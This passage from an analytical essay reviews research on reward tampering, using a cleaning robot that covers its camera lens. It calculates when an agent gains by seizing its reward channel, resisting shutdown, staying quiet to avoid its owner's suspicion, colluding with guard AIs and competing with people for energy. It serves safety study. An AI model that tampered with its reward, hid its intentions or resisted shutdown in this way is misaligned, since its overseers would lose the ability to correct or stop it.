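This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because both estimates favour honest work. The estimate for using the box counts no reward if the box does not exist, while the estimate for honest work assumes a full reward of 1 in every world without a box. If honest work earns 0.8 in both kinds of world, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.8. The bound is looser when honest work earns little, because it never falls below one half, even though an agent whose honest work earned nothing would have reason to try the box at any probability above zero. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the agent uses the box by the time P passes the bound.

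The paper calls its results "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. The argument here assumes that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as required. It also compares using the box with not using it as though the agent had to choose permanently, but a robot that can cover its lens for one step and then go back to cleaning has an easier choice.

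### The price of a takeover

Suppose the robot is certain to succeed but needs k steps to reach the lens, perhaps because it has to build a ladder, and earns nothing during that time. It then earns 1 at every step. With geometric discounting, the takeover is worth γᵏ/(1 − γ) and honest work is worth r̄/(1 − γ), so the takeover pays when

γᵏ > r̄

For r̄ = 0.8, the robot would accept up to 22 steps without reward at γ = 0.99, and up to 223 at γ = 0.999. If taking over gives a higher discounted return than cleaning, the robot has no reason to wait, because another step of cleaning gives a reward of 0.8 but delays that higher return.

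The robot can accept a much longer preparation if it keeps cleaning while it prepares. If building the ladder reduces its reward only from 0.8 to 0.7 per step, the takeover increases its total discounted reward when γᵏ is greater than 1/3, so at γ = 0.99 the preparation can take up to 109 steps. If preparing doesn't reduce its reward at all, the takeover increases the total however long the preparation takes.

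Now suppose the takeover needs only one step but succeeds with probability P. A successful robot earns 1 from that step onwards. An unsuccessful one earns 0 for that step and goes back to cleaning. The attempt is then worth

P · 1/(1 − γ) + (1 − P) · γr̄/(1 − γ)

This is more than r̄/(1 − γ), the value of honest work, when

P > r̄(1 − γ)/(1 − γr̄)

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.008/0.208, or about 4 per cent. It is this low because the robot risks only a single reward of 0.8 for the chance to raise its value from 80 to 100.

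If the owner responds to a failed attempt by switching the robot off permanently, the robot risks losing all 80 to gain 20, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, P, is above 80 per cent. An owner who can detect failed attempts may therefore get more protection from responding to them than from a better lock. A lock that cut the chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent would not deter a robot that could try again with little to lose.

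Trying to take over the reward channel can also help the agent learn what determines its reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure which of two models of its reward is correct. In one, the reward is whatever a keyboard or camera delivers. In the other, it depends on how satisfied the operators are. The paper argues that a purely Bayesian agent, which averages over its models, would benefit from experimenting with wireheading to find out which model is right.

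The paper's alternative is a pessimistic agent, which values each action at the lowest value it has under any model the agent still takes seriously. If the robot's reward might depend on its owner's satisfaction, covering the lens could be worth about 0, while cleaning is worth 80 under both models. The pessimistic robot would therefore keep cleaning and would not run the experiment. This protection works only while the robot still takes the satisfaction model seriously.

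### What a short horizon prevents

A designer might try to discourage takeovers by choosing a smaller γ. The table shows how this affects three decisions when honest work earns 0.8 per step. In the last column, the robot covers the lens immediately and earns 1 per step until its owner notices and switches it off for good. If the owner takes n steps to do this, covering the lens gives more discounted reward than honest work when γⁿ is less than 0.2.

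| γ | Longest takeover without reward that still pays | Chance of success above which a reversible attempt pays | Steps at full reward that outweigh a permanent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 steps | 67% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 steps | 29% | 16 |
| 0.99 | 22 steps | 3.8% | 161 |
| 0.999 | 223 steps | 0.4% | 1,609 |

A short horizon discourages slow and uncertain takeovers, but it also makes punishment less effective. At γ = 0.5, the robot would accept permanent shutdown in return for three steps with the lens covered, and below γ = 0.2 a single step would be enough. If a takeover works immediately, sacrifices no reward and has no later consequences, the robot prefers it at every γ, even γ = 0, because it raises the immediate reward from 0.8 to 1.

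Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive a condition that points the same way. They use the game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid and grows when it eats seeds, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. They add a "drug" that pays x times as much as a seed but makes the snake grow faster, so the rest of the game is harder. If the grid is n squares wide and the snake starts with length L₀, an agent will prefer a drug that leaves it with a worse future whenever

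(x − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

The right-hand side is the number of empty squares at the start, which limits how much the agent can lose by spoiling the rest of the game. A smaller γ increases the left-hand side, so it makes the condition easier to satisfy.

The experiments provide only weak support. They use an 8 × 8 grid, an initial length of 4 and γ = 0.9, so x would have to be more than 55 to satisfy the condition. Behzadan and colleagues say they chose x = 6 to satisfy it, but that value makes the left side 5.6 and the right side 60. Agents that trained with the drug scored worse than those that trained without it. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but that difference was not significant, and the researchers suggest that the agents may have become stuck in a mediocre strategy. The drug is also an ordinary item in the game that gives the reward its designers specified, so eating it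 is only analogous to tampering.

A short planning horizon can delay an agent's takeover of its reward channel without removing the incentive for it. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates this with a small approximation of AIXI. The agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile lets it modify its sensors so that every observation carries the largest reward the software can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until the second tile comes within that range, then abandons the search and goes straight to that tile.

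The demonstration includes no statistics, and its reward is not bounded by 1. An agent would accept almost any loss or risk for a reward of 10¹⁶, whereas the cleaning robot can gain only 0.2 per step by covering its lens. The example therefore shows how a planner finds a shortcut, but not how much an agent with bounded reward would sacrifice to reach one.

### When tampering beats every honest action

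*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves a general result for takeovers that involve no cost or delay. The world in its model has a hidden state, and the reward depends only on what the agent observes. Honest actions influence the observation only by changing the state, while a manipulation can change the observation directly. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that

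- some manipulation earns an expected reward of 1;
- no honest action earns an expected reward above r*, which is less than 1;
- the manipulation is available in every state.

Under these assumptions, the optimal agent prefers the manipulation to every honest action in every state, whatever the value of γ.

To prove this, first consider an agent that manipulates its reward at every step. It earns the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ), so this is the optimal value of every state. Now suppose the agent takes one honest action before doing whatever is best. It earns at most r* immediately and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The loss is therefore at least

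1/(1 − γ) − (r* + γ/(1 − γ)) = 1 − r*

Covering the lens now is worth 100 to the robot. Cleaning for one step first is worth 0.8 + 99 = 99.8, which is 0.2 less. This difference is the same at every γ, because the robot can cover the lens at the next step either way.

The lemma depends heavily on the assumption that the manipulation is always available. This excludes locked doors, failed attempts and owners who uncover the lens. If the robot can reach the lens only occasionally, it will clean between those occasions, and it will also gain from anything that makes them more frequent. If it needs k steps without reward to reach the lens, the lemma no longer applies, and the robot's choice again depends on whether γᵏ is greater than r̄.

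The assumption that honest work earns less than 1 suggests a possible defence, which is to have the camera give the full reward of 1 to any reasonably clean floor. A robot that could always earn this reward by cleaning would gain nothing by covering the lens, and it would prefer to clean if covering the lens carried any risk of lowering its reward.

But the robot would have to be sure of those full marks, and muddy visitors could occasionally lower its score. If honest work earned 0.99 on average, the robot would still gain by covering the lens if it could do so without losing any reward. A takeover that meant losing or risking reward would be much less attractive. At γ = 0.99, the robot would no longer accept even one step without reward, and it would make a reversible attempt only if the chance of success were above about 50 per cent. But generous marking also gives the robot no reason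 to make a reasonably clean floor any cleaner.

The lemma also requires the manipulation to yield a reward of 1 every time the agent uses it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* studies a case in which the agent can always tamper but can gain only a limited total reward by doing so. The agent has three "needs" that build up over time. Its drive is the sum of their squares, and its reward is the decrease in drive, which is negative when the drive rises. A tamper action resets all three needs to zero, which yields a reward of 0.75 at the start of an episode. Repeating the action immediately yields almost nothing, because the needs must grow back first, and the agent loses reward while they do.

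Gains and losses cancel over an episode, so no policy can collect more than the initial drive of 0.75 from this reward. The agent also has a task, such as finding a key and unlocking a door to reach a goal, which gives a reward of up to 1 on completion. The paper calculates the returns of various solutions on 200 sampled layouts for each of two tasks. At every setting where tampering was possible, the best solution that included tampering received at least 1.46, while an agent that failed the task could receive at most 0.75.

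In these layouts, an optimal agent may tamper once or twice but still completes the task. A small penalty for each press can prevent even that much tampering. In a simplified version of the key-and-door task, the penalty must exceed 0.0114 if the needs grow slowly, or 0.035 if they grow faster. These results describe optimal behaviour, and the agents trained in the paper did much worse.

Bounding the reward at each step does not stop an agent from collecting it repeatedly, which is why covering the lens is worth 100 to the robot in the example. The needs-based reward also limits the total, so the agent soon gets all it can from tampering and has to do the task to earn more.

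### What the agent protects afterwards

The delusion box gives the agent full reward at every step, so the agent can't gain more, though it may still have something to lose. Ring and Orseau explore this by placing the agent's own program in the inner environment, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. They compare the reward agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise.

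In one special case, the only two possible programs are the original reward agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box deliver a reward of 0. The original agent can set its reward to 1 and still receive accurate information about the inner environment.

Under these conditions, an optimal reward agent behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent. The reward agent sets its reward to 1 as long as its program is intact. If it receives a reward of 1, its program must be intact, because the simpleton receives 0. The two agents therefore have the same utility at every step, and they also have the same horizon.

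The argument applies to agents that already know the true environment. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that learning agents will behave similarly and become identical in the limit, but they do not prove this. The equivalence also depends on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton kept the reward at 1, the reward agent would lose nothing by being replaced, since it preserves its program only because its reward depends on doing so.

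Ring and Orseau note that a survival agent can avoid danger better if it understands its environment, so it benefits from exploring as long as this seems safe. In some environments, however, it will stop exploring. If it comes to believe that an action deletes its program, even for one step, it may never try that action again, and so never find out whether the danger has passed.

### Would a wireheaded agent be passive?

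One argument for passivity is that a clever agent would take the easiest route to high reward and then stop. *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay in a series on arguments against existential risk from AI, presents a version of this argument, which is informal despite the essay's title. On this view, an AI capable of killing everyone in pursuit of its goal would find it easier to hack its own reward, for example by bribing someone to change its code, so non-catastrophic wireheading would be the most likely way for a very capable AI to go wrong.

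The calculations above support the first part of the argument, since a cheap takeover is attractive to an agent that maximises received reward. But they do not show that it stops there. Suppose the robot has covered its lens and at each step has a probability p of losing its reward permanently. It earns 1 now and continues with probability 1 − p, so the value V of its secured reward satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, which gives

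V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

| Risk of permanent loss per step | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 99 |
| 0 | 100 |

At a risk of 1 per cent per step, covering the lens is worth less than honest work, which is worth 80 if it carries no such risk, so the robot would keep cleaning. It would cover the lens only if it could bring the risk below about 0.25 per cent per step. An owner might therefore see years of good work from a robot that would cover the lens if inspections became infrequent enough.

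Once the lens is covered, the robot also has a reason to reduce the risk. At γ = 0.99, reducing it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the value from 50 to 91, and the robot would go without reward for up to 29 steps to achieve this. If it can keep the lens covered while it works, it loses no reward in the meantime, so even a tiny reduction in risk is worthwhile. The bound on reward limits what the robot can gain from further protection, but no other activity would gain it more.

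How far the agent would go to protect its reward channel depends on where the remaining risks come from. If the only threat is its owner, a robot might lock the door. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* suggests that stable wireheading "could plausibly require asserting control over all existing infrastructure", which would bring the agent into conflict with people. This is a conjecture about the world and does not follow from the value equations. Further protection also adds less and less value. Reducing the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent adds 8 to the robot's value, and removing the rest adds 1.

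Protective action can also increase the risk. A locked door may make the owner suspicious, so the robot might do better to stay still and avoid attention. It would look passive, but would act as soon as it found a safer way to protect its reward. Protection is also worth more when the discount factor is higher. Eliminating a 1 per cent risk per step raises the value from 1.98 to 2 at γ = 0.5, but from 91 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

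If there is no risk, every action earns the same reward and the agent has no preference among them. In Aslanides' demonstration, for example, the agent loses interest in anything useful once it has modified its sensors. The theory does not predict that an indifferent agent will do nothing. Ring and Orseau's agent breaks ties by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order, and that action could be harmful.

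### Death and the sign of the reward

The table above assumes that a robot that loses its reward receives 0 forever. Switching the robot off has the same effect, because the standard value function counts no reward after the observations end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that every policy has the same value whether death ends the observations or leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent can therefore act to avoid death without explicitly representing it.

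Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

This dependence on sign is unusual. In an interaction that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the interaction can end, the agent collects the constant only until it does, so the constant can change the agent's choices. The table shows the effect on the robot at γ = 0.99.

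| Range of rewards | Clean forever | Keep the lens covered forever | Switch off at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| −0.9 to 0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.1 to −0.1 | −30 | −10 | 0 |

Covering the lens is worth 20 more than cleaning in every row, so negative rewards do not make tampering less attractive, but they do change how the robot ranks switching off, which is the worst option in the first row and the best in the last. With rewards from −1 to 0, a robot that has covered its lens has no reason to resist being switched off, though it does have a reason to resist an owner who would uncover the lens and keep it running.

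Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. Once competent enough, an agent with such rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself instead of improving itself further. Its designers would not need to specify or enforce a forbidden condition that a clever agent might evade. They acknowledge, however, that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The agent would also do useful work only until it found a way to end the interaction, such as the off switch on a cleaning robot.

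The effect of the sign depends on treating the end of the observations as death. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and examine a rule that assumes the worst possible rewards from that point on. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this rule gives the same values as death does. But if rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 at every step, so the agent would no longer prefer the observations to end. Under this rule, adding a constant to every reward would again leave the agent's choices unchanged.

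The choice between the death and ignorance readings can reverse a decision even when rewards are positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2, the lowest possible reward is 1. The risky policy is worth 2/3 under the death reading and 4/3 under the ignorance rule, while the safe policy is worth 1. Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. Death seems the more natural reading for a robot with an off switch, but less so for a program in AIXI's prior that merely fails to produce another prediction.

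An agent that has to learn about its environment may also come to underestimate its risk of death. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, it shifts its belief away from the true, risky environment and towards one that is safe but otherwise identical. Only its own death could shift its belief the other way, and it cannot learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying from the actions it actually takes falls to zero, whatever the true chance is.

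For example, suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step and to no risk. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 27 per cent, and after 500 steps less than 1 per cent. It therefore has less and less reason to guard against shutdown. This gives the passivity argument some support, although the robot would be guarding less because of a mistaken belief.

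The effect has limits. An agent that never takes an action gets no evidence about whether that action is safe. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is harmless and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI always takes the harmless action and continues to believe that the other might kill it. The bias also doesn't apply to every way of losing the reward. If the owner uncovers the lens and leaves the robot running, the robot observes the loss and can raise its estimate of the risk.

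## How can an agent come to value the signal instead of what it stands for?

The preceding calculations assumed that the robot knew how much reward it would receive with its lens covered, and that it valued only the reward it received. An agent's goal may be received reward by definition, as it is for Ring and Orseau's reward agent. An agent might instead treat rewards as evidence about what it is supposed to achieve, and conclude that the signal itself is the goal. Training on reward might also produce a policy that pursues the signal, although nothing in its design required this.

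### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They conclude that it can never separate the message from what the message is meant to report. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may decide that the sending of the reward pleased them instead, and no observation can prove it wrong.

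Michael Cohen explains the thought experiment behind this problem in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect this number.

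The example uses a magic box to rule out misspecification. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a designer could avoid the problem by thinking harder about what to reward. Here the designer's reward rule is exactly right, but a physical process still has to carry the number to the agent.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. (Cohen mentions others, such as the number that the reading program sends down a wire.) The two numbers are equal as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so the agent cannot tell from experience which hypothesis is true. If the distal hypothesis is true, the agent can get more reward only by improving the world, but if the proximal one is true, it need only put a sheet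 of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

The agent can also use the sheet of paper to test the distal hypothesis. If it holds the paper in front of the camera and receives a 1 while the box shows a lower number, the hypothesis is false. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to find out, because the answer affects every reward it will receive afterwards.

### One trial with the lens covered

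The cleaning robot faces the same ambiguity. Its reward might depend on the floor (distal) or on whatever reaches the image sensor (proximal). Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the proximal hypothesis, a probability of 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(data | proximal) / P(data | distal)

While the lens is clear, any given score is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however long the robot cleans. This holds even if the scores are noisy, as long as the noise is the same under both hypotheses.

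Now the robot covers the lens for one step and leaves the floor dirty. The proximal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 and the distal hypothesis predicts 0. If each hypothesis gives the other's predicted reward a 1 per cent chance, receiving a reward of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the proximal hypothesis by 99. The odds rise to 11 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent, and a second such trial raises them to 1,089 to 1.

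The robot has correctly learned that the number it receives follows the sensor. It is wrong only about what its designer meant by the number, and further rewards cannot correct that. The designer might try to correct it during training by covering the lens and pressing a button to signal that the resulting score doesn't count. Cohen considers a similar proposal in the Hear This Idea interview. But the agent can revise the proximal hypothesis so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This makes the hypothesis slightly more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether enough such complications could stop an agent from considering it.

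### How much doubt makes a test worthwhile

Let p be the robot's probability for the proximal hypothesis, and c the reward it loses by running the test if the distal hypothesis is true. At γ = 0.99, a successful test raises its value from 80 to 100, so testing pays when 20p is greater than (1 − p)c, or

p > c/(20 + c)

If the robot has to stop cleaning for a step, c is 0.8 and the threshold is 3.8 per cent, the same as for a takeover attempt that can fail without lasting harm. A robot that starts at 10 per cent would run the test.

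A prior that favours simple hypotheses could keep p below this threshold. In AIXI's prior, each extra bit in a program's description halves its weight. If the test loses the agent 0.8 in reward, the odds on the proximal hypothesis must exceed 4(1 − γ), which is 1 to 25 at γ = 0.99. Five extra bits in that hypothesis's description would be enough to prevent the test. At γ = 0.999999 it would take 18, so a fairly small difference in complexity could deter even a very far-sighted robot.

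However, the robot may find a test that sacrifices less reward. If it can cover the lens and go on sweeping, the distal hypothesis predicts the usual 0.8 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The test then sacrifices no reward, so it is worth running if the robot gives the proximal hypothesis any probability above zero. A bias against that hypothesis stops the robot from covering the lens only if every available test sacrifices some reward, or if the robot rules the hypothesis out completely.

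### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Michael Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates and defends. The first four in the table imply that the agent will test the hypotheses and intervene in its reward. Adding the other two implies that this will lead to a conflict with people. For each assumption, Cohen estimates the chance that it fails for at least a given share of very advanced agents, if their developers don't try to avoid it. These estimates are personal judgements, not measurements, and he deliberately makes them generous to optimists.

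| Assumption | Chance of failure, and for what share of agents | What might make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human | 10%, for at least 5% | High reward without any reasoning about where reward comes from |
| 2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | 40%, for at least 40% | Risk aversion, quantilisation |
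| 3. It probably has no large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one | 25%, for at least 35% | A narrow world, such as a chess board |
| 4. Experiments to separate the two are possible, and cost little according to both | 30%, for at least 30% | Myopia, or an end to visible rewards |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions | 15%, for at least 10% | Physical isolation |
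| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible | 5%, for at least 1% | No design in particular |

By these estimates, the assumption about rational learning is the most likely to fail widely. But the argument depends most on the assumption about inductive bias, because an agent that never seriously considers the proximal hypothesis will not test it, however well it plans. This assumption also varies the most with the agent's circumstances.

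Cohen gives chess as an example of a setting where it fails. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards needs a short description to predict that winning earns reward. The proximal hypothesis needs a longer one, because it has to describe the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the winner. An agent that works in the real world may need to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen also expects developers to give agents world models that already include such knowledge. He argues that an agent that dismissed the proximal hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less capable.

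This last step is less secure. An agent could be open-minded about physics and medicine but biased about the source of its reward, and that bias would do it no harm in an environment where the two hypotheses always predict the same rewards. Cohen's reasoning makes such a bias unlikely to arise by accident, but it doesn't rule out a designer building one deliberately.

### From a covered sensor to competition for resources

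After the test, the agent acts on the proximal hypothesis and tries to keep the camera's number at its maximum for as long as possible. Like the robot that has covered its lens, it can then raise its value only by reducing the chance of losing what it has. Cohen and his co-authors differ from the earlier calculations in how far they expect this to go. In the University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says that the agent can always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, and always will, even to guard against a comet.

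The bound on reward does not prevent this, because a little more protection still adds more value than anything else the agent could do. People need some of the same energy to grow food. The fifth assumption implies that a sufficiently advanced agent could probably gain control of the energy, and the sixth implies that it would probably win the contest, which would leave people without the resources to survive.

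Cohen argues that even if the agent altered only the memory cell that stores its reward, its owners would notice and switch it off, so under any hypothesis consistent with its experience it would still need to prevent them from interfering. He does not expect merely human-level systems to pose this threat, because an agent that could not resist being switched off would gain nothing by revealing its intentions.

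Using other AI systems as guards would not necessarily help. If the first four assumptions also hold for the guards, each would intervene in its own reward when it could. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Cohen accepts that two agents with opposed rewards might keep each other in check, but considers this balance unstable because it ends as soon as one gains an advantage.

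The argument is weakest where it moves from "would benefit from more security" to "would use all available energy". Cohen himself says that an agent whose reward is almost certain should avoid unprecedented actions, such as breaking open its own computer, in case something goes wrong. The same caution would apply to vast construction projects. A maximising agent stops expanding when the next measure would add more risk than it removes, and the value equations do not determine where that point lies. The agent might still expand far beyond what people could tolerate before reaching it.

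### What might break the argument

Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to avoid the problem, and give their main concerns about each.

A myopic agent maximises only the next reward or the next few. An experiment then takes up a larger share of the time it cares about, so the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward may fail. At γ = 0, the robot would give up a reward of 0.8 to cover its lens only if it already considered the proximal hypothesis more than 80 per cent likely. Myopia therefore discourages the robot from finding out what covering the lens does, but does not stop a robot that already knows from covering it. Cohen also warns that a one-hour limit may not be safe if an hour and a half is enough for the agent to break the clock that ends the period.

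One proposal combines myopia with physical isolation. A human operator is sealed in with the agent, which can only display text. The agent cares only about reward it receives before the operator leaves, and sensors end the session early if the seal is at risk. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would have no reason to arrange anything outside. Its usefulness is then limited to what the operator understands and brings out.

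Imitation learning trains a system to predict what a person would do. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an enormous prediction error. Cohen would prefer developers to use only imitation learning, but he expects that some will want systems that do better than the people they imitate.

Quantilisation is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. The system acts as a person might on an attempt better than, say, 90 per cent of their usual ones. Cohen thinks a much stricter version, which selects the best one in a trillion, could be useful and safe if the imitation were exact. But a good predictor is never completely certain about a new situation, and might assign a one-in-a-million probability to actions that no person would take. That is a million times the probability of the slice from which the quantiliser selects, so the selection could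 consist entirely of these actions, which would make the system an ordinary maximiser. Cohen suggests a predictor that leaves part of its probability unassigned when it is unsure, and asks for more human demonstrations instead.

Risk aversion makes the assumption of rational learning less likely to hold, because the pessimistic agent described earlier does not experiment with its reward. When all its options look bad, it hands over to a human mentor, and it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor. How far it would surpass the mentor depends on how pessimistic it is. Cohen said in the interview that he was having difficulty making such agents work in practice.

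In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward and instead infers a person's goal from their actions. A similar ambiguity arises, because a person's recorded actions reliably bring about something the person wants and also reliably cause humanlike actions to be recorded in the agent's machine. An agent that took the second effect to be the goal would seize the machine so that it keeps recording such actions. Cohen thinks an agent might find this interpretation less plausible than the corresponding one for rewards, but he does not consider the problem solved.

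Cohen's essay adds a possibility that the paper missed. If an agent stops seeing its rewards and knows this, no experiment can distinguish the two hypotheses, and it can only maximise a weighted average of them. Suppose the robot stops receiving scores while it still assigns the proximal hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. Covering the lens and leaving the floor dirty has an expected reward of 0.1 per step, and ordinary cleaning has 0.8. Cleaning with the lens covered has 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so the robot would cover the lens and keep cleaning. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 under both hypotheses, so the proximal one cannot dominate the average when its probability is small. The drawback is that the agent can no longer learn much more about its goal.

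### Does training make reward the goal?

The argument so far concerns an agent that already tries to find out what produces its reward. Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" questions whether training would produce such an agent. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in the bin becomes more likely to head for the bin when it sees rubbish, whether or not it thinks about reward.

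Suppose the robot later learns that a person gives the reward by pressing a button. It could press the button itself, but it would judge this plan by the motives it acquired in training, which concern rubbish, so Turner questions whether it would want the button at all. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward do not settle this, because they typically assume that the agent tries every action often enough, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. He accepts that AIXI would pursue its reward, but does not regard it as the limit that trained systems approach.

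Cohen replies with a task that seems to require attention to reward. An agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds to find out what raises the score and the later rounds to raise it. Some critics answered that people approach a new game with ideas about what counts as success and revise them as they play. Cohen considers this the same behaviour, since the agent is measuring success by reward. Once training has produced this strategy, he expects the agent to consider it in other settings and find that it works there too.

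The example shows that an agent that learns new tasks as it goes must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. Cohen points out that this observation need not be a number. For a chatbot, it could be a user's words of praise, and the chatbot could gain by interfering with the microphone. But the example does not show that the agent will apply the strategy everywhere. A person who plays for points in a game does not usually look for points at dinner, and a robot might likewise chase scores in new games but want its own floor to be clean.

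Turner also points to people, who learn partly from reward signals in the brain but mostly care about friends, food or work rather than the signals. Cohen objects that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because much of what they want is innate. Sexual attraction, for example, can begin before any experience that could have rewarded it. If Cohen is right, people's indifference to their own reward signals is weak evidence about a system whose goals come only from reward, but his objection is not evidence that such a system seeks reward.

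Evolution selected people for the number of their descendants, but few people pursue that goal directly. Turner concludes that selection for a quantity need not produce something that pursues it. For example, if the only red object in training is also the goal, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select only on lives that people actually live, so it has had no time to adjust human motives to sperm banks. A training program with a learned model of the world could simulate such a situation in advance and correct the policy for it. This reply is strongest for training methods that use a world model, and Turner's essay largely does not cover those methods.

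The disagreement is partly about wording. Cohen would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say it wants to win, and he treats these descriptions as equivalent. In his terms, Turner's rubbish-collecting robot has a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis. The substantive question is how likely training is to produce that bias, and whether it would persist as agents became more capable. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms treat reward as a target. It cites the writer gwern, who argued against Turner that a broad range of algorithms do. Algorithms that choose actions by their predicted reward treat reward as a target by construction, so the dispute is about other algorithms.

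### When training might select for reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a more recent paper, considers which motives training would favour. It starts with the rival predictions that powerful AI systems will seek reward, have a mixture of context-specific habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Supporters of each prediction can point out that a system with the predicted motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

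Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the model, uses "motivation" to mean a pattern in a system's computation that favours actions predicted to lead to some result. A reward-seeking motivation favours actions predicted to earn high reward. The term describes the system's behaviour and does not imply that the system has a coherent long-term goal or a distinct part that contains the motive.

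In a training room where the lens is out of reach, a motive to clean and a motive to score well earn the same reward, so selection by reward alone cannot separate them. Which motive the agent learns must then depend on other factors, such as which is easier to learn. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is a natural candidate because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary intermediate reasoning. A system with an unrelated long-term goal would first have to work out that earning reward now would serve that goal later. But other simple goals have the same advantage, such as having one's actions reinforced or being the model that developers deploy. The argument therefore supports a family of motives close to reward, not reward-seeking in particular.

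Varied training could favour such motives further. Suppose a robot trains on twenty chores, with a hundred rewarded attempts at each. A motive that concerns only sweeping can be strengthened a hundred times, while a motive to score well can be strengthened two thousand times if it influences every attempt. Turner's essay acknowledges this effect. However, reward can strengthen the motive to score well only if it is already present, and the motive must also make good behaviour easier to learn than separate habits would. If the robot still has to learn every chore in detail, the motive to score well saves it little learning.

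Pretraining on large amounts of text makes the first condition easier to meet, because language models may already be able to reason about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a note added in 2025, Turner conceded that he had not understood this in 2022, and that training from human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously as a system's main motive.

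*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model omits the effect of reflection and deliberation on a system's motives, a limit that matters for Cohen's argument. An agent clever enough to ask what its rewards have been tracking might revise a motive that training gave it, or might equally decide to protect it, and selection during training does not determine which it does.

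### What each side predicts

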